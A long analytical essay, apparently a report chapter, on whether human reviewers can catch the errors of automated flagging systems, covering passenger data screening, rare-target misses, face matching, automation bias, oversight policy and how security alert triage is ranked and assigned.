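In 2025 passengers and cases both rose by 15%, while arrests rose by only 2%. The number of posts had risen by only 7.5%, to 100, when the government answered in June 2026, so there were about 2,470 cases for each post, 7% more than before. Requests to search stored data rose by 48%, to 7,120. The unit again reviewed everything, so it either had spare capacity in 2024, moved people from other tasks or spent less time on each case.

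The patterns are the only part of the system designed to find people the police do not already know, and they produced less than 2% of the cases in 2025. The number of results they produced fell by a third in a year, although the number of patterns in use grew from 56 in May 2024 to 83 in October 2025. The government does not publish how many pattern cases remain after review, so outsiders cannot tell whether the patterns became more precise or merely flagged fewer people.

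The system also needs staff who don't review results. The office that receives and prepares the data had about 145 people in June 2026 and wanted 21 more.

### Why more German matches now survive review

The system's first results were far worse. In its first year, the software produced 94,098 matches from about 3.5 million records on 1.2 million passengers, and only 277 of those matches, or 0.3%, passed review. The share rose to 1.8% in 2019 (1,960 of 111,588 matches) and 6.8% in 2020 (5,347 of 78,179). It was about 20% by 2022 and just over 40% in 2024 and 2025.

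Part of this improvement comes from a change in how the government counts. Until 2023 it compared the number of cases passed on with the number of individual matches, and one passenger could generate several matches on the same flight. Since 2024 it has grouped these into one case. The share passed on rose from 18% in 2023 to 42% in 2024, and the new counting method probably explains much of that increase.

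Searches for objects explain another part. In its answer for 2023, the government describes the cases passed on as searches for people and documents, so the objects are probably in large part passports and identity cards reported lost or stolen. A document number either matches or it doesn't, whereas thousands of people may share a name. In the first years, bookings often lacked a date of birth and the software also matched similar spellings, so reviewers had to reject many innocent people with the same or similar names. The figures for 2018 to 2020 appear to count only people, but in 2024 handovers from searches for objects equalled three quarters of all the cases passed on.

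Matching must also have become more precise for people. If reviewers confirmed every object match in 2024, and each of the 67,059 handovers was a separate case, then they passed on 22,923 of the 147,181 other cases, or 16%, compared with 0.3% in the first year. The 2024 share was higher if they rejected some object matches or if several handovers came from one case.

The software also flags a far smaller share of passengers than it did in the first year, when there were nearly eight matches for every 100 passengers. Even if each flagged passenger accounted for three of those matches, about one for each record, the software flagged 2.6% of passengers that year, compared with 0.14% in 2024. At the 2.6% rate, the 2024 passengers would have produced about four million cases, and at 2,300 cases a post the unit would have needed more than 1,700 posts. Better matching has therefore done much more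 than hiring to keep the work manageable.

The government has published much less about what the object searches achieve. It says it has no analysis of what officers did after the 67,059 handovers in 2024 or the 76,204 in 2025. A match may be accurate but of little use, for example if a traveller reported a passport lost, then found it and used it. Nobody can calculate from public figures how much of their time reviewers spent on such cases.

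Officers also don't find every passenger whose case is passed on. In 2024, they found 10,426 people, fewer than half of the roughly 22,900 who seem to be the subjects of cases that don't involve objects. According to the members of parliament who asked for the figures, many people in the data booked a flight but never took it. Reviewers may therefore correctly confirm a match before departure for someone who then doesn't fly.

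### The EU-wide figures

Other EU countries run similar systems. The European Commission's review of them, *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), reports that in 2018 the software flagged 0.25% of passengers for further examination and units passed on 0.04%. In 2019 the shares were 0.59% and 0.11%. Reviewers therefore rejected 84% of the flagged passengers in 2018 and 81% in 2019.

Some of the rejected matches were correct. The directive covers only terrorism and serious crime, and some countries tell their units not to pass on a correct match if the police want the person for a less serious offence. The Commission acknowledged that the figures are rough, because countries counted differently and many systems were new. Germany's survival rate in 2019 was 1.8%, about a tenth of the EU-wide rate, and Austria's was even lower.

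The Commission concluded from these figures that the systems identify high-risk passengers without disturbing ordinary travellers. By the time it published them, a Belgian court had already asked the EU Court of Justice whether the directive was lawful. The Court of Justice later treated the substantial number of wrong matches as a reason to read the directive strictly.

For passengers as a whole, 0.59% is small, and more than 99% of them never came to an official's attention, but those the software flagged had a high chance of having been flagged wrongly. The Commission accepted that a false match intrudes on someone's rights more than storing their data does, because staff never see most stored records.

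A flag rate of 0.59% is high for the reviewers. If German software had flagged that share of passengers in 2024, the BKA unit would have received about 907,000 cases, more than four times the actual number. At 2,300 cases per post, the unit would have needed nearly 400 posts.

The Commission also reports that answering requests from police and other units takes up review time. Staff in several countries worried that the fast-growing number of requests would create too much work and cause delays. Some authorities sent broad, vague requests to many countries at once, and even refusing these took time. Airlines send the booking data 24 to 48 hours before departure, so a unit can use that time to work through a busy morning's matches, unlike an analyst with a 30-minute limit.

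In some countries, units rarely heard what happened to the cases they passed on. The authorities that received the cases cited confidentiality, data protection and the length of investigations as reasons for not reporting back. Without knowing the outcomes, staff find it hard to tell which kinds of match waste their time, which makes it hard to improve the matching.

More reliable data could also reduce the number of reviews. Booking records contain whatever the passenger or travel agent typed, and airlines do not verify it. New EU rules will require airlines to send passport details as well, partly so that authorities can check the bookings against them. The central system that will distribute this data was still under construction in June 2026, according to the German government.

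### The EU travel authorisation system

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will automatically screen people who can visit Europe without a visa, such as American and British tourists. They will have to apply online before travelling to any of 30 countries. Software will decide most applications, and people will examine the rest.

ETIAS, the EU's travel authorization scheme, is not yet running. In August 2026, *EU again pushes back ETIAS travel authorization scheme, with launch date uncertain* (Donmez, 2026) reported another postponement. One cause was the technical faults and long queues that had affected the Entry/Exit System, which records travellers' fingerprints and faces at the border. In the autumn, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told member states that ETIAS would start in 2027, according to Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku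 uniju!*. The Commission had not set a date by November. Poland was planning for a launch between April and June, according to Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe*.

Guidance for travellers describes the share of automatic decisions only as "most". austria.info's *ETIAS* says that most applicants will get an answer within minutes and the rest within four days. Officials can take up to 14 days longer if they need more information, and up to 30 days longer if they invite the applicant to an interview.

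"Most" could mean 90% or 99%, and the number of staff needed depends heavily on the exact share. As an invented example, suppose that 20 million people apply in a year, a manual review takes half an hour, and each reviewer has 1,320 productive hours a year. Reviewing 1% of applications would occupy about 76 full-time reviewers, and reviewing 10% would occupy about 760.

The four-day limit would help such a team through a busy weekend, but if more applications needed review every day than the staff could handle, the queue would pass four days and keep growing. At the BKA, a late review may let a wanted person leave the airport. With ETIAS, a late review would mainly affect the applicants, most of them probably harmless, who could miss their flights.

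## Does a human check catch the machine's mistakes?

A reviewer can mistakenly approve a false flag, which lets the agency act against somebody of no interest. A reviewer can also dismiss a correct flag, and then probably nobody will look at it again.

These mistakes combine with the filter's own by multiplication. Let r be the share of correct flags that reviewers approve, and w the share of false flags that they wrongly approve. With d and f as the filter's detection rate and false positive rate:

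**Detection rate after review = d × r**

**False positive rate after review = f × w**

The table applies this to the hypothetical agency's 10,090 flagged messages a day, assuming that it has enough staff to read them all.

| Reviewers | Correct flags approved | Correct flags dismissed | False flags approved | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the agency acts on every flag) | 90 | 0 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
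| r = 90%, w = 5% | 81 | 9 | 500 | 14% |
| r = 90%, w = 1% | 81 | 9 | 100 | 45% |
| r = 70%, w = 1% | 63 | 27 | 100 | 39% |
| r = 50%, w = 1% | 45 | 45 | 100 | 31% |

Even reviewers who dismiss half of the correct flags remove 9,900 of the 10,000 false ones. Their wrong dismissals are hard to notice because only 45 of the 9,945 dismissed messages are of interest. If a supervisor reopened 100 of the dismissed messages at random, there would be about a two-in-three chance that none were of interest.

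Review helps only if reviewers approve right flags at a higher rate (r) than wrong ones (w). If they approve 95% of both, review achieves no more than deleting 5% of the flags at random.

### A simulation in which more review lowered detection

Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, simulated a team that protects computer networks. Three detectors together flagged 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. Analysts reviewed a random share of the alerts, and software acted on the rest. When the analysts' capacity rose from 12% to 100% of the alerts, the share of harmless events that led to action fell from 12.6% to 0.7%. But the share of attacks detected also fell, from 97.1% to 88.5%.

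The fall in detection follows from two assumptions. Aljumaily and colleagues assumed, without measuring any analysts, that analysts recognise 90% of real attacks and wrongly approve 5% of false alarms. They also assumed that the software acts successfully on every alert nobody reviews, so human review of a real attack can only lower the detection rate. With full review, detection is 98.4% × 90%, or 88.5%.

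If the agency instead ignores unread alerts, as GCHQ did with most messages from known targets, more review would raise detection, from about 11% at the lowest capacity to 88.5% at full capacity with the same analysts. Anyone applying the simulation to a security agency first needs to know what happens to the results that nobody reads.

The fall in detection may also be acceptable. Attacks made up 2% of the simulated events, so 100,000 events would include 2,000 attacks. Moving from 12% review to full review would prevent about 11,660 actions against harmless events but miss 172 more attacks, or one for every 68 mistakes avoided. That trade is worthwhile if the action is to lock someone out of an account for an hour, but not if a single attack could shut down a refinery.

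In Aljumaily and colleagues' equations, the rates of misses and false actions change linearly as review capacity grows. If every miss and every false action does a fixed amount of harm, the least harmful choice is therefore always to review either nothing or everything, although they suggest that the best amount lies somewhere in between. A middle amount could be best if analysts reviewed alerts in order of priority, or made more mistakes as their workload grew. The simulation includes neither, and they list both as future work.

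### Why people miss rare targets

The simulated analysts were equally accurate however many attacks they saw, but real people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In a later experiment with X-ray images of baggage, volunteers missed 20% of targets when half the bags contained one, and 46% when 2% did.

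Training does not remove the effect. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found that 125 newly trained screeners also missed a larger share of targets when 5% or fewer of the bags contained one. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a smartphone game about airport security and found that players were very bad at finding the rarest items. Detection fell logarithmically, by about the same amount for each tenfold drop in an item's frequency.

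The frequency of targets in a reviewer's queue is the filter's precision. At the hypothetical agency, 0.9% of flagged messages are of interest, close to the 1% in the first experiment. If analysts also missed 30% of them, they would find 63 of the 90. At the lower threshold in the earlier example, the filter flags 95 messages of interest, but they make up only 0.3% of the queue. If this lower frequency raised the miss rate to 34%, analysts would still find only about 63, even with enough staff to read three times as many messages. Reading a message differs from searching a picture, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

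Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. The results fit the two-curve model, in which a reviewer, like a filter, has some ability to separate targets from everything else (the distance between the curves) and a threshold for calling something a target. Rarity had no reliable effect on the ability but greatly raised the threshold. People who miss more rare targets therefore usually raise fewer false alarms. A higher threshold suits someone who wants to be right as often as possible, but not a security agency that mainly wants to avoid misses.

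The threshold moved further when experimenters told people after each image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which probably teaches people to expect nothing. In some experiments the effect appeared only with feedback. Caruso and colleagues cite examples from face matching, road hazards and the identification of cancerous blood cells, which was tested with experts as well as novices. Their combined figures imply that a sizeable effect usually remains without feedback, but laboratory studies may exaggerate the bias in agencies such as passenger information units, where staff rarely learn whether they were right.

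The size of the effect is uncertain for other reasons too. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which may mean that journals favored striking results. Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons. An earlier experiment with radiologists and novices, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, did not find more misses when targets were rare.

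Psychologists also disagree about the cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of images, and attributed most misses to wandering attention. If they are right, an agency should try to keep reviewers engaged and correct their expectations. Some experiments support this. Motivation reduced the effect in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, although rarity still influenced them more than reward did.

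### Faces chosen because they look alike

Software that works well can make a reviewer's task harder. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) studied the Australian Passport Office, where software compares each applicant's photograph with existing passports to catch people applying under a second name. The software returns the eight most similar faces from a database of more than a million, and an officer decides whether any of them is the applicant.

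White and colleagues built lists of this kind from real passport photographs and placed an older photograph of the applicant in half of them. Each participant judged 180 lists and had up to 18 seconds for each.

| Group | People tested | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review such lists in their daily work | 24 | 48.1% |
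| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Somebody who answered "no match" every time would have scored 50% and found no matches. The officers found some of the matches but also chose many wrong faces. Accuracy ranged from 20% to 85% among the passport staff and was unrelated to years in the job.

The examiners' advantage came from choosing fewer wrong faces. When the applicant was on the list, the examiners were as likely as everyone else to say that nobody matched. Hiring similar experts might therefore do more to protect innocent people than to keep reviewers from dismissing correct flags. With only seven examiners, their true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 85%.

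People do better on easier comparisons. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked passport officers to compare photo cards with the people carrying them. The officers wrongly accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. A stranger holding the wrong card may look only a little like the photograph, but face recognition software searches a huge database for the strangers who look most like the applicant, so reviewers see the faces most likely to fool them. The same applies to the British police searches of custody photographs.

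White and colleagues suggested in 2015 that the whole system's accuracy might be about half of the software's benchmark score. This estimate is too simple for a working passport office, where only about one application in 400 may be fraudulent. Nearly every list would contain no match, so the number of innocent applicants under suspicion would depend almost entirely on how often officers choose a face when they should choose none. Officers could also miss a larger share of matches than in the experiment, because matches would be much rarer.

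### Attention over a shift

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They noticed fewer jumps after the first half hour, a decline psychologists call a vigilance decrement. Experiments like Mackworth's are probably the basis for an EU rule that limits airport screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray images at a time. American screeners have a 30-minute limit, but *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, by Speed, Silva and colleagues, found it unclear where that number came from.

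Working screeners' performance declines less than the rules suggest. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes a laboratory test in which one group of screeners worked for an hour without stopping and another took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Both groups maintained their performance for the full hour. However, their willingness to call something a threat changed over time, and continuous work may have caused more distress.

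Buser and her colleagues then followed screeners at a European airport for four months. The screeners worked in a separate room and inspected images in sessions of up to an hour. As a session went on, they worked faster and sent fewer harmless bags for a further search. The share of threats they found fell only when they had to inspect many images a minute. Buser concludes that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes.

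Face matching seems harder. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* cites experiments in which people became much worse, over a single long session or under time pressure, at noticing that two photographs showed different people. Camera operators may have an even harder task, because they have to notice an event before they can judge it. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes simulations in which people watching several cameras missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours.

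The hypothetical overloaded team could clear its queue with 43-second checks, but Buser found that airport screeners' performance declined over time when they worked at high speed. An agency that tests fast review only in the first 20 minutes of a shift could therefore overestimate how well people would do by the end of it.

### Agreeing with the machine

Automation bias affects reviewers even when they are alert and have something to find. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, tested it on 23 fingerprint examiners during their normal casework. Software gives examiners a ranked list of prints that might match one from a crime scene. The researchers supplied 3,680 lists and moved the correct print up or down. Examiners' chance of missing the correct print depended on where it appeared. They were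 also more likely to wrongly identify a print as the match if it was near the top of a list, sometimes when the correct print was further down.

Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

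A very precise filter may make this worse. The Croydon pilot had only one false alert, so the officers reviewing facial recognition matches almost never had a reason to disagree. The machine's mistakes then become rare targets themselves, and a reviewer who approved every alert would nearly always be right. Human review may therefore give the few people wrongly flagged by such a system less protection than people wrongly flagged by a less precise one.

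### Checks that exist only in form

Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that the military had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants (*'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza*, +972 Magazine and Local Call, April 2024). One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. The officers said that the main check was whether the target was a man, and that the military knew from a sample of several hundred that the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

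The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law. Outsiders cannot check either account. The two are partly compatible, because officers may fail to do what the rules require.

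If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked, and checking the target's sex would have caught only cases where the system had confused a man with a woman. Reviewers may have had time for longer checks. Checking 60 targets at 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes, and an officer with even two hours could have spent two minutes on each. Pressure to approve targets quickly, or confidence in the system, would explain the 20-second checks better than the number of targets, unless other duties filled the officer's day.

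Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that weak human checks can do more harm than no checks. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that require or recommend such oversight and found that they rely on people to do things people do badly in experiments, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong. The policies then make faulty tools appear acceptable. An agency can buy a system it would otherwise have had to reject, on the grounds that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame that person.

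Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency adopted the tool. Intelligence agencies could hardly publish all of that evidence, but a parliamentary committee or an independent commissioner with access to secrets could examine it.

One reply is that oversight has purposes besides accuracy. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list several other roles for the human reviewer, including taking responsibility, treating the affected person with dignity, and slowing a process down. They agree with Green that lawmakers often add a reviewer without thinking about what that reviewer can do, but they want laws to state the role and support it properly. The responsibility argument is weak when a reviewer has 20 seconds, because it is unfair to hold people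 responsible for a decision they had no real chance to make.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers are unreliable and proposes designing institutions to allow for this, as democracies do with officials. Shared decisions and independent scrutiny of the overseers would limit the damage from any one person's mistakes. This answers much of Green's objection, but each added safeguard takes staff time.

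The arithmetic also offers a partial reply to Green's argument, which concerns the decision to adopt the tool. At the hypothetical agency, reviewers who dismiss half of the correct flags still prevent 9,900 wrongful actions a day. German reviewers rejected 58% of the passenger cases they received in 2024, so they were clearly not approving everything. But if the agency would never have dared to act on 10,000 false flags a day without reviewers, then the remaining 100 people a day wrongly come under suspicion because the reviewers are there.

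### What the remedies cost

In **double review**, two people read each message separately, which halves the number of messages a team can read. Suppose each of the 20 reviewers recognises 70% of messages of interest and wrongly approves 1% of the others. The agency sets its threshold so that the reviewers can read every flagged message.

| Arrangement | Messages read a day | Messages of interest among them | Messages of interest approved | False flags approved |
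|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 1,440 | 77 | 54 | 14 |
| Two readers, either can approve | 720 | 71 | 65 | 13 |
| Two readers, both must approve | 720 | 71 | 35 | Fewer than 1 |

Double review finds 11 more messages of interest than single review if one approval is enough, even though the team reads half as many messages. If both readers must approve, it finds 19 fewer than single review. Requiring both approvals, as the EU's double check of biometric identifications does, suits a decision to arrest someone, where a false approval does the most harm, but it would be a poor way to search for an unknown plot.

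The table assumes that the two readers make independent mistakes. Some messages will fool both, but double review in which either reader can approve a message still finds more if the second reader recognises at least a fifth of what the first misses. If a single reader recognises more than about 92%, the agency does better reading twice as many messages once each.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite one study in which double reading reduced misses of rare targets and another in which it did not. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes the pairs in the second study as working together on the same search, so they may have influenced each other.

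A second opinion also adds little if neither reader has enough information. In *Implementing Active Learning in Cybersecurity* (Chung, Wang and colleagues, 2023), ten analysts at a financial company decided which emails might be leaking confidential data. To protect privacy, they saw subject lines and attachment names but not the text. They spent about half a minute on each email. Agreement among those who judged the same emails was low and generally fell over eight rounds. The analysts received no feedback and did not discuss their decisions, which may be why agreement fell.

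**Blind review.** A reviewer can record a judgement before seeing the filter's score and then decide whether the score changes it. If this adds 30 seconds to a five-minute review, the team of 20 reads about 1,310 messages a day instead of 1,440. Showing possible face or fingerprint matches in random order takes almost no extra effort and removes the influence of their ranking.

Reviewers still know that the software flagged the item. To hide that, the agency would have to mix in items the software did not flag. Adding one unflagged message for every flagged one would halve the number of flagged messages the team could review and expose more innocent people's messages to a reader. An agency might accept this for photographs but would struggle to justify it for private correspondence.

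**Seeded test cases.** Airports project fictional weapons into the X-ray images of about 1% to 4% of real bags and tell the screener immediately afterwards that the weapon was fictional. Screeners therefore see threats more often, and airports can measure each person's detection rate. Becker and colleagues tested this idea with 102 students, who searched images for a letter T among L-like shapes. Of 250 ordinary images, 10% contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 more images that all contained a T, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary images, with hardly any more false alarms.

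The improvement took extra time. The added images increased the workload by a fifth, and students took 8% longer over ordinary images that contained no target. Together these reduced the number of ordinary images they could search in an hour by about 23%, not counting time spent on feedback.

In another experiment, students looked for two different letters, and how much the test images helped them find each letter depended on how often it appeared in those images. Eye tracking suggested that the tests drew people's eyes to similar shapes without making them search more of the image. An agency that seeds its queue with messages about explosives should therefore not expect reviewers to get better at noticing a plot to poison a reservoir. Seeding may also be no better than adding a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection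 over double screening.

Seeding works as a way to measure reviewers, but it takes time. Buser found that about 100 test images per screener give a reasonably reliable score, and that this score can indicate how well people detect real threats. A reviewer who reads 72 messages a day, 2% of them seeded, would need about 14 weeks to see 100 seeded messages. The tests also have to be realistic. Buser cites a study in which a third of the projected images looked artificial, so screeners could have learned to spot the fakes.

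The same measurements can help an agency choose its reviewers. White and colleagues recommended this in 2015 because some people were much better than others. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* describes a test for this purpose, based on the passport task. Selection does not slow reviews down, but an agency that rejects half of its staff has to find replacements.

If the team's 20 reviewers took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of reading, and the breaks came out of their six reading hours, they would read 960 messages a day instead of 1,440. With a break after every 40 minutes, they would read 1,152. Less time is lost if reviewers rotate to other useful work, as airport screeners do when they search bags by hand. Buser's results suggest an agency would gain more from slowing the pace than from adding breaks to a slow task.

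Forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the rare-target effect in the experiments that Becker and colleagues review, and neither did showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. A compulsory delay can also reduce the number of messages a team reviews. In the earlier example, nine messages in ten take two minutes and the tenth takes 32. A five-minute minimum would raise the average from 5 minutes to 7.7 and reduce the team's output from 1,440 messages a day to about 935, mostly by making people wait over messages they had already judged.

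Recording review times would take much less work. A supervisor who saw that half of a team's approvals took under 20 seconds could ask what the reviewers were checking and have someone else reread a sample of those approvals.

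## Can ranking, selective referral and language models raise the limit?

An agency with a fixed number of reviewers can change which results they read, who reads each one, and how much of the material software processes first. Most of the publicly available evidence comes from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computer networks for break-ins. Their software raises alerts all day, nearly all about harmless activity, and analysts decide which to close and which to pass on for fuller investigation.

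### Reading the most promising results first

Suppose the hypothetical agency sorts its 10,090 flagged messages by score, and its 20 reviewers start at the top. A common measure of such a ranking is *precision among the top k*, the share of the first k results that are of interest. Ndichu and colleagues recommend setting k to the number of results the team can read in a day, although most of the studies they surveyed do not measure rankings at all. The two-curve model gives these figures:

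| Messages read from the top (k) | Of interest | Precision among the top k |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48 | 48% |
| 500 | 67 | 13% |
| 1,440 | 77 | 5.3% |
| 10,090 | 90 | 0.9% |

The team can read 1,440 messages and finds 77 of interest, the same number as with a higher threshold, because both methods use the same score and so select the same messages. Ranking helps when the volume varies, because reviewers can get further down the list on a quiet day and stop earlier on a busy one without anyone resetting a threshold.

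A ranking can also account for the harm a miss would do. A message with a 1% chance of revealing a £10 million loss has an expected value of £100,000, while one with a 20% chance of revealing a £100,000 fraud has an expected value of £20,000, so the first should rank higher. Ranking by severity alone would ignore the probabilities, and Ndichu and colleagues cite several surveys that describe this method as inadequate.

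To find more than 77 messages with the same staff, the agency needs a better score. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested several ways of combining weak signals in a simulated technology company with about 415,000 logged events a day. One method reduces the weight of a signal if the rule behind it fires often:

**Weight = signal score ÷ (1 + firings a day ÷ 10)**

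It then combines the weights of all signals about the same person or device:

**New risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − weight)**

If two rules each fire ten times a day, a signal with a score of 1 from each has a weight of 0.5. Together the two signals give a risk of 0.75, above the alert threshold of 0.7. If the rules each fire 90 times a day, each weight is 0.1 and the combined risk is only 0.19. This method found 62% of attacks with 30 false alarms a day, compared with 290 false alarms a day for a similar method that discounted frequent rules less.

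Canale also grouped alerts about the same person, device or service into dossiers. An analyst team that opened only the ten highest-ranked dossiers each day found 46% of attacks if the software also passed risk between linked accounts and devices, and 21% if it did not. But these gains depend on network size. When Canale multiplied the people and traffic by ten, one of the better methods found 32% of attacks within ten false alarms a day, down from 62%.

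The hypothetical agency leaves 8,650 messages unread, of which 13 are of interest. If nobody ever reads any of them, the agency cannot learn that its ranking is wrong about some kind of message. Intezer's *Alert fatigue is costing you* makes this point about low-severity alerts. Intezer sells security software, but the reasoning does not depend on which product a team buys. Canale's results suggest that the ranking would be least reliable for new kinds of message. Detection by the best-performing combination fell from 97% to 30% on attack types added after the rules had been tuned.

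The agency would gradually learn what its ranking overlooks if reviewers read a small random sample of the messages left off their daily list. Suppose they replace the last 100 messages on the list each day with 100 picked at random from the rest. They would find about one message of interest a week in the sample and miss about four a week that they would have found on the list.

### How many alerts go uninvestigated

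Estimates of the share of alerts that security teams leave unread range from 28% to 62%. *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (Expert Insights, 2026) reports an average of 28% in a survey of 250 professionals. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) puts the share at nearly half in many organisations. The Hacker News (2026) reports a vendor's claim of about 60%, and *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) cites an earlier study that found 62%.

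Companies with commercial interests funded the work behind several of these figures. Prophet Security, which sells AI for this work, commissioned the survey of 250 people. The company TandemTrace sponsored the paper by Fuchs, which was published by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. The sources may also count different things, since an "alert" can mean anything a detector produces or only what remains after software has merged duplicates. Fuchs reports more than 3,000 alerts a day. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026) gives a median of roughly 100, with a mean close to 1,000 because a few organisations receive so many.

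Even at the lowest volume, many teams cannot investigate every alert thoroughly. Prophet Security's respondents needed about 75 minutes on average for a thorough investigation. At that rate, 100 alerts take 125 hours, which would occupy 21 analysts with six productive hours each. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) reports that a fully staffed centre most often has two to ten people. Most teams must therefore close many alerts after a brief look or leave them unopened.

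The damage this does is harder to estimate. In the Prophet Security survey, 60% of respondents said an alert nobody investigated had later become a serious incident. A team that receives 100 alerts a day and leaves 28% unread ignores about 10,000 a year, so one incident could mean that one ignored alert in 10,000 mattered.

The load also changes how people work, an effect security staff call *alert fatigue*. Ndichu and colleagues define it by three quantities, any of which may exceed what a team can tolerate: the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, the false positive rate, and the loss of accuracy during a shift. Overloaded analysts write rules that suppress whole groups of alerts, skim by severity, or rely on the tool's severity score. These habits save time but can leave an attacker undetected. The evidence on accuracy is weaker than that on volume because it comes largely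 from analysts' own impressions.

Some older systems have reduced analysts' workload without language models. Ndichu and colleagues describe DeepCASE, which groups events that follow similar sequences of activity, so an analyst judges a whole group at once. On real company data, it reduced the workload by about 90% and very rarely underestimated a risk. But one mistaken judgement applies to every event in the group. The method also relies on repetition, which is common in computer logs and probably less common in private messages.

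### Sending each case to the right reviewer

A referral band sends doubtful cases to a person without considering how skilled or busy each reviewer is. *Learning to defer* is a family of methods that also estimate how likely a person is to get a case right. Early versions could overload the best analyst by sending them every difficult case.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, proposed a method called DeCCaF that respects each person's limit. Most of them worked for Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software. The method works as follows:

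1. A classifier learns from past cases to estimate the chance that a new case is fraudulent, and so the chance that its own decision would be right.
2. A second model learns to estimate the chance that a particular analyst would be right about a particular case. It learns from the whole team's past decisions and needs only one analyst's decision per case, whereas most earlier methods needed every analyst to judge every case.
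3. Both models give more weight to expensive mistakes. At the standard setting, accepting a fraudster costs as much as wrongly rejecting about 17 honest applicants.
4. The agency divides the work into batches, such as a day's cases, and enters how many each analyst can take.
5. A solver assigns every case in the batch to one analyst or to the classifier, so that the total below is as high as possible and nobody exceeds their limit.

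**Expected correct decisions = Σ P(the assigned decider gets case i right)**

When good analysts are scarce, assigning a batch of cases together can produce more correct decisions than giving each case in turn to the best available analyst. Suppose Anna and Ben each have time for one case. Anna has a 95% chance of getting the first case right and a 90% chance with the second, while Ben has 90% and 60%. If Anna takes the first case because she is better at it, Ben gets the second, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. If they swap, it is 1.8.

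Alves and colleagues tested the method, DeCCaF, on artificial bank account applications modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and nine simulated analysts and the classifier each decided roughly a tenth of them. The six scenarios combined two alert rates with three settings for the relative cost of mistakes. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average and was clearly better than the alternatives in five scenarios. In the sixth it did no better than random assignment.

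In the scenario with more alerts and standard costs, the errors per 100 alerts were equivalent to 4.01 missed frauds when the classifier decided every case. This fell to 3.5 when cases were assigned to the team at random and to 3.19 when DeCCaF assigned them. Most of the improvement therefore came from having analysts, and the rest from matching cases to them.

The method improves decisions without increasing the number of cases a person can review. If it raised the hypothetical reviewers' recognition rate from 70% to 75%, they would approve 58 of the 77 messages of interest they read, instead of 54. The agency would also need to know which past decisions were right, something that passenger information units, for example, seldom find out. Alves and colleagues add that the best analysts might receive the hardest cases and then look worse in staff appraisals. They suggest giving everyone some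 random cases, which would also show whether people's accuracy had changed.

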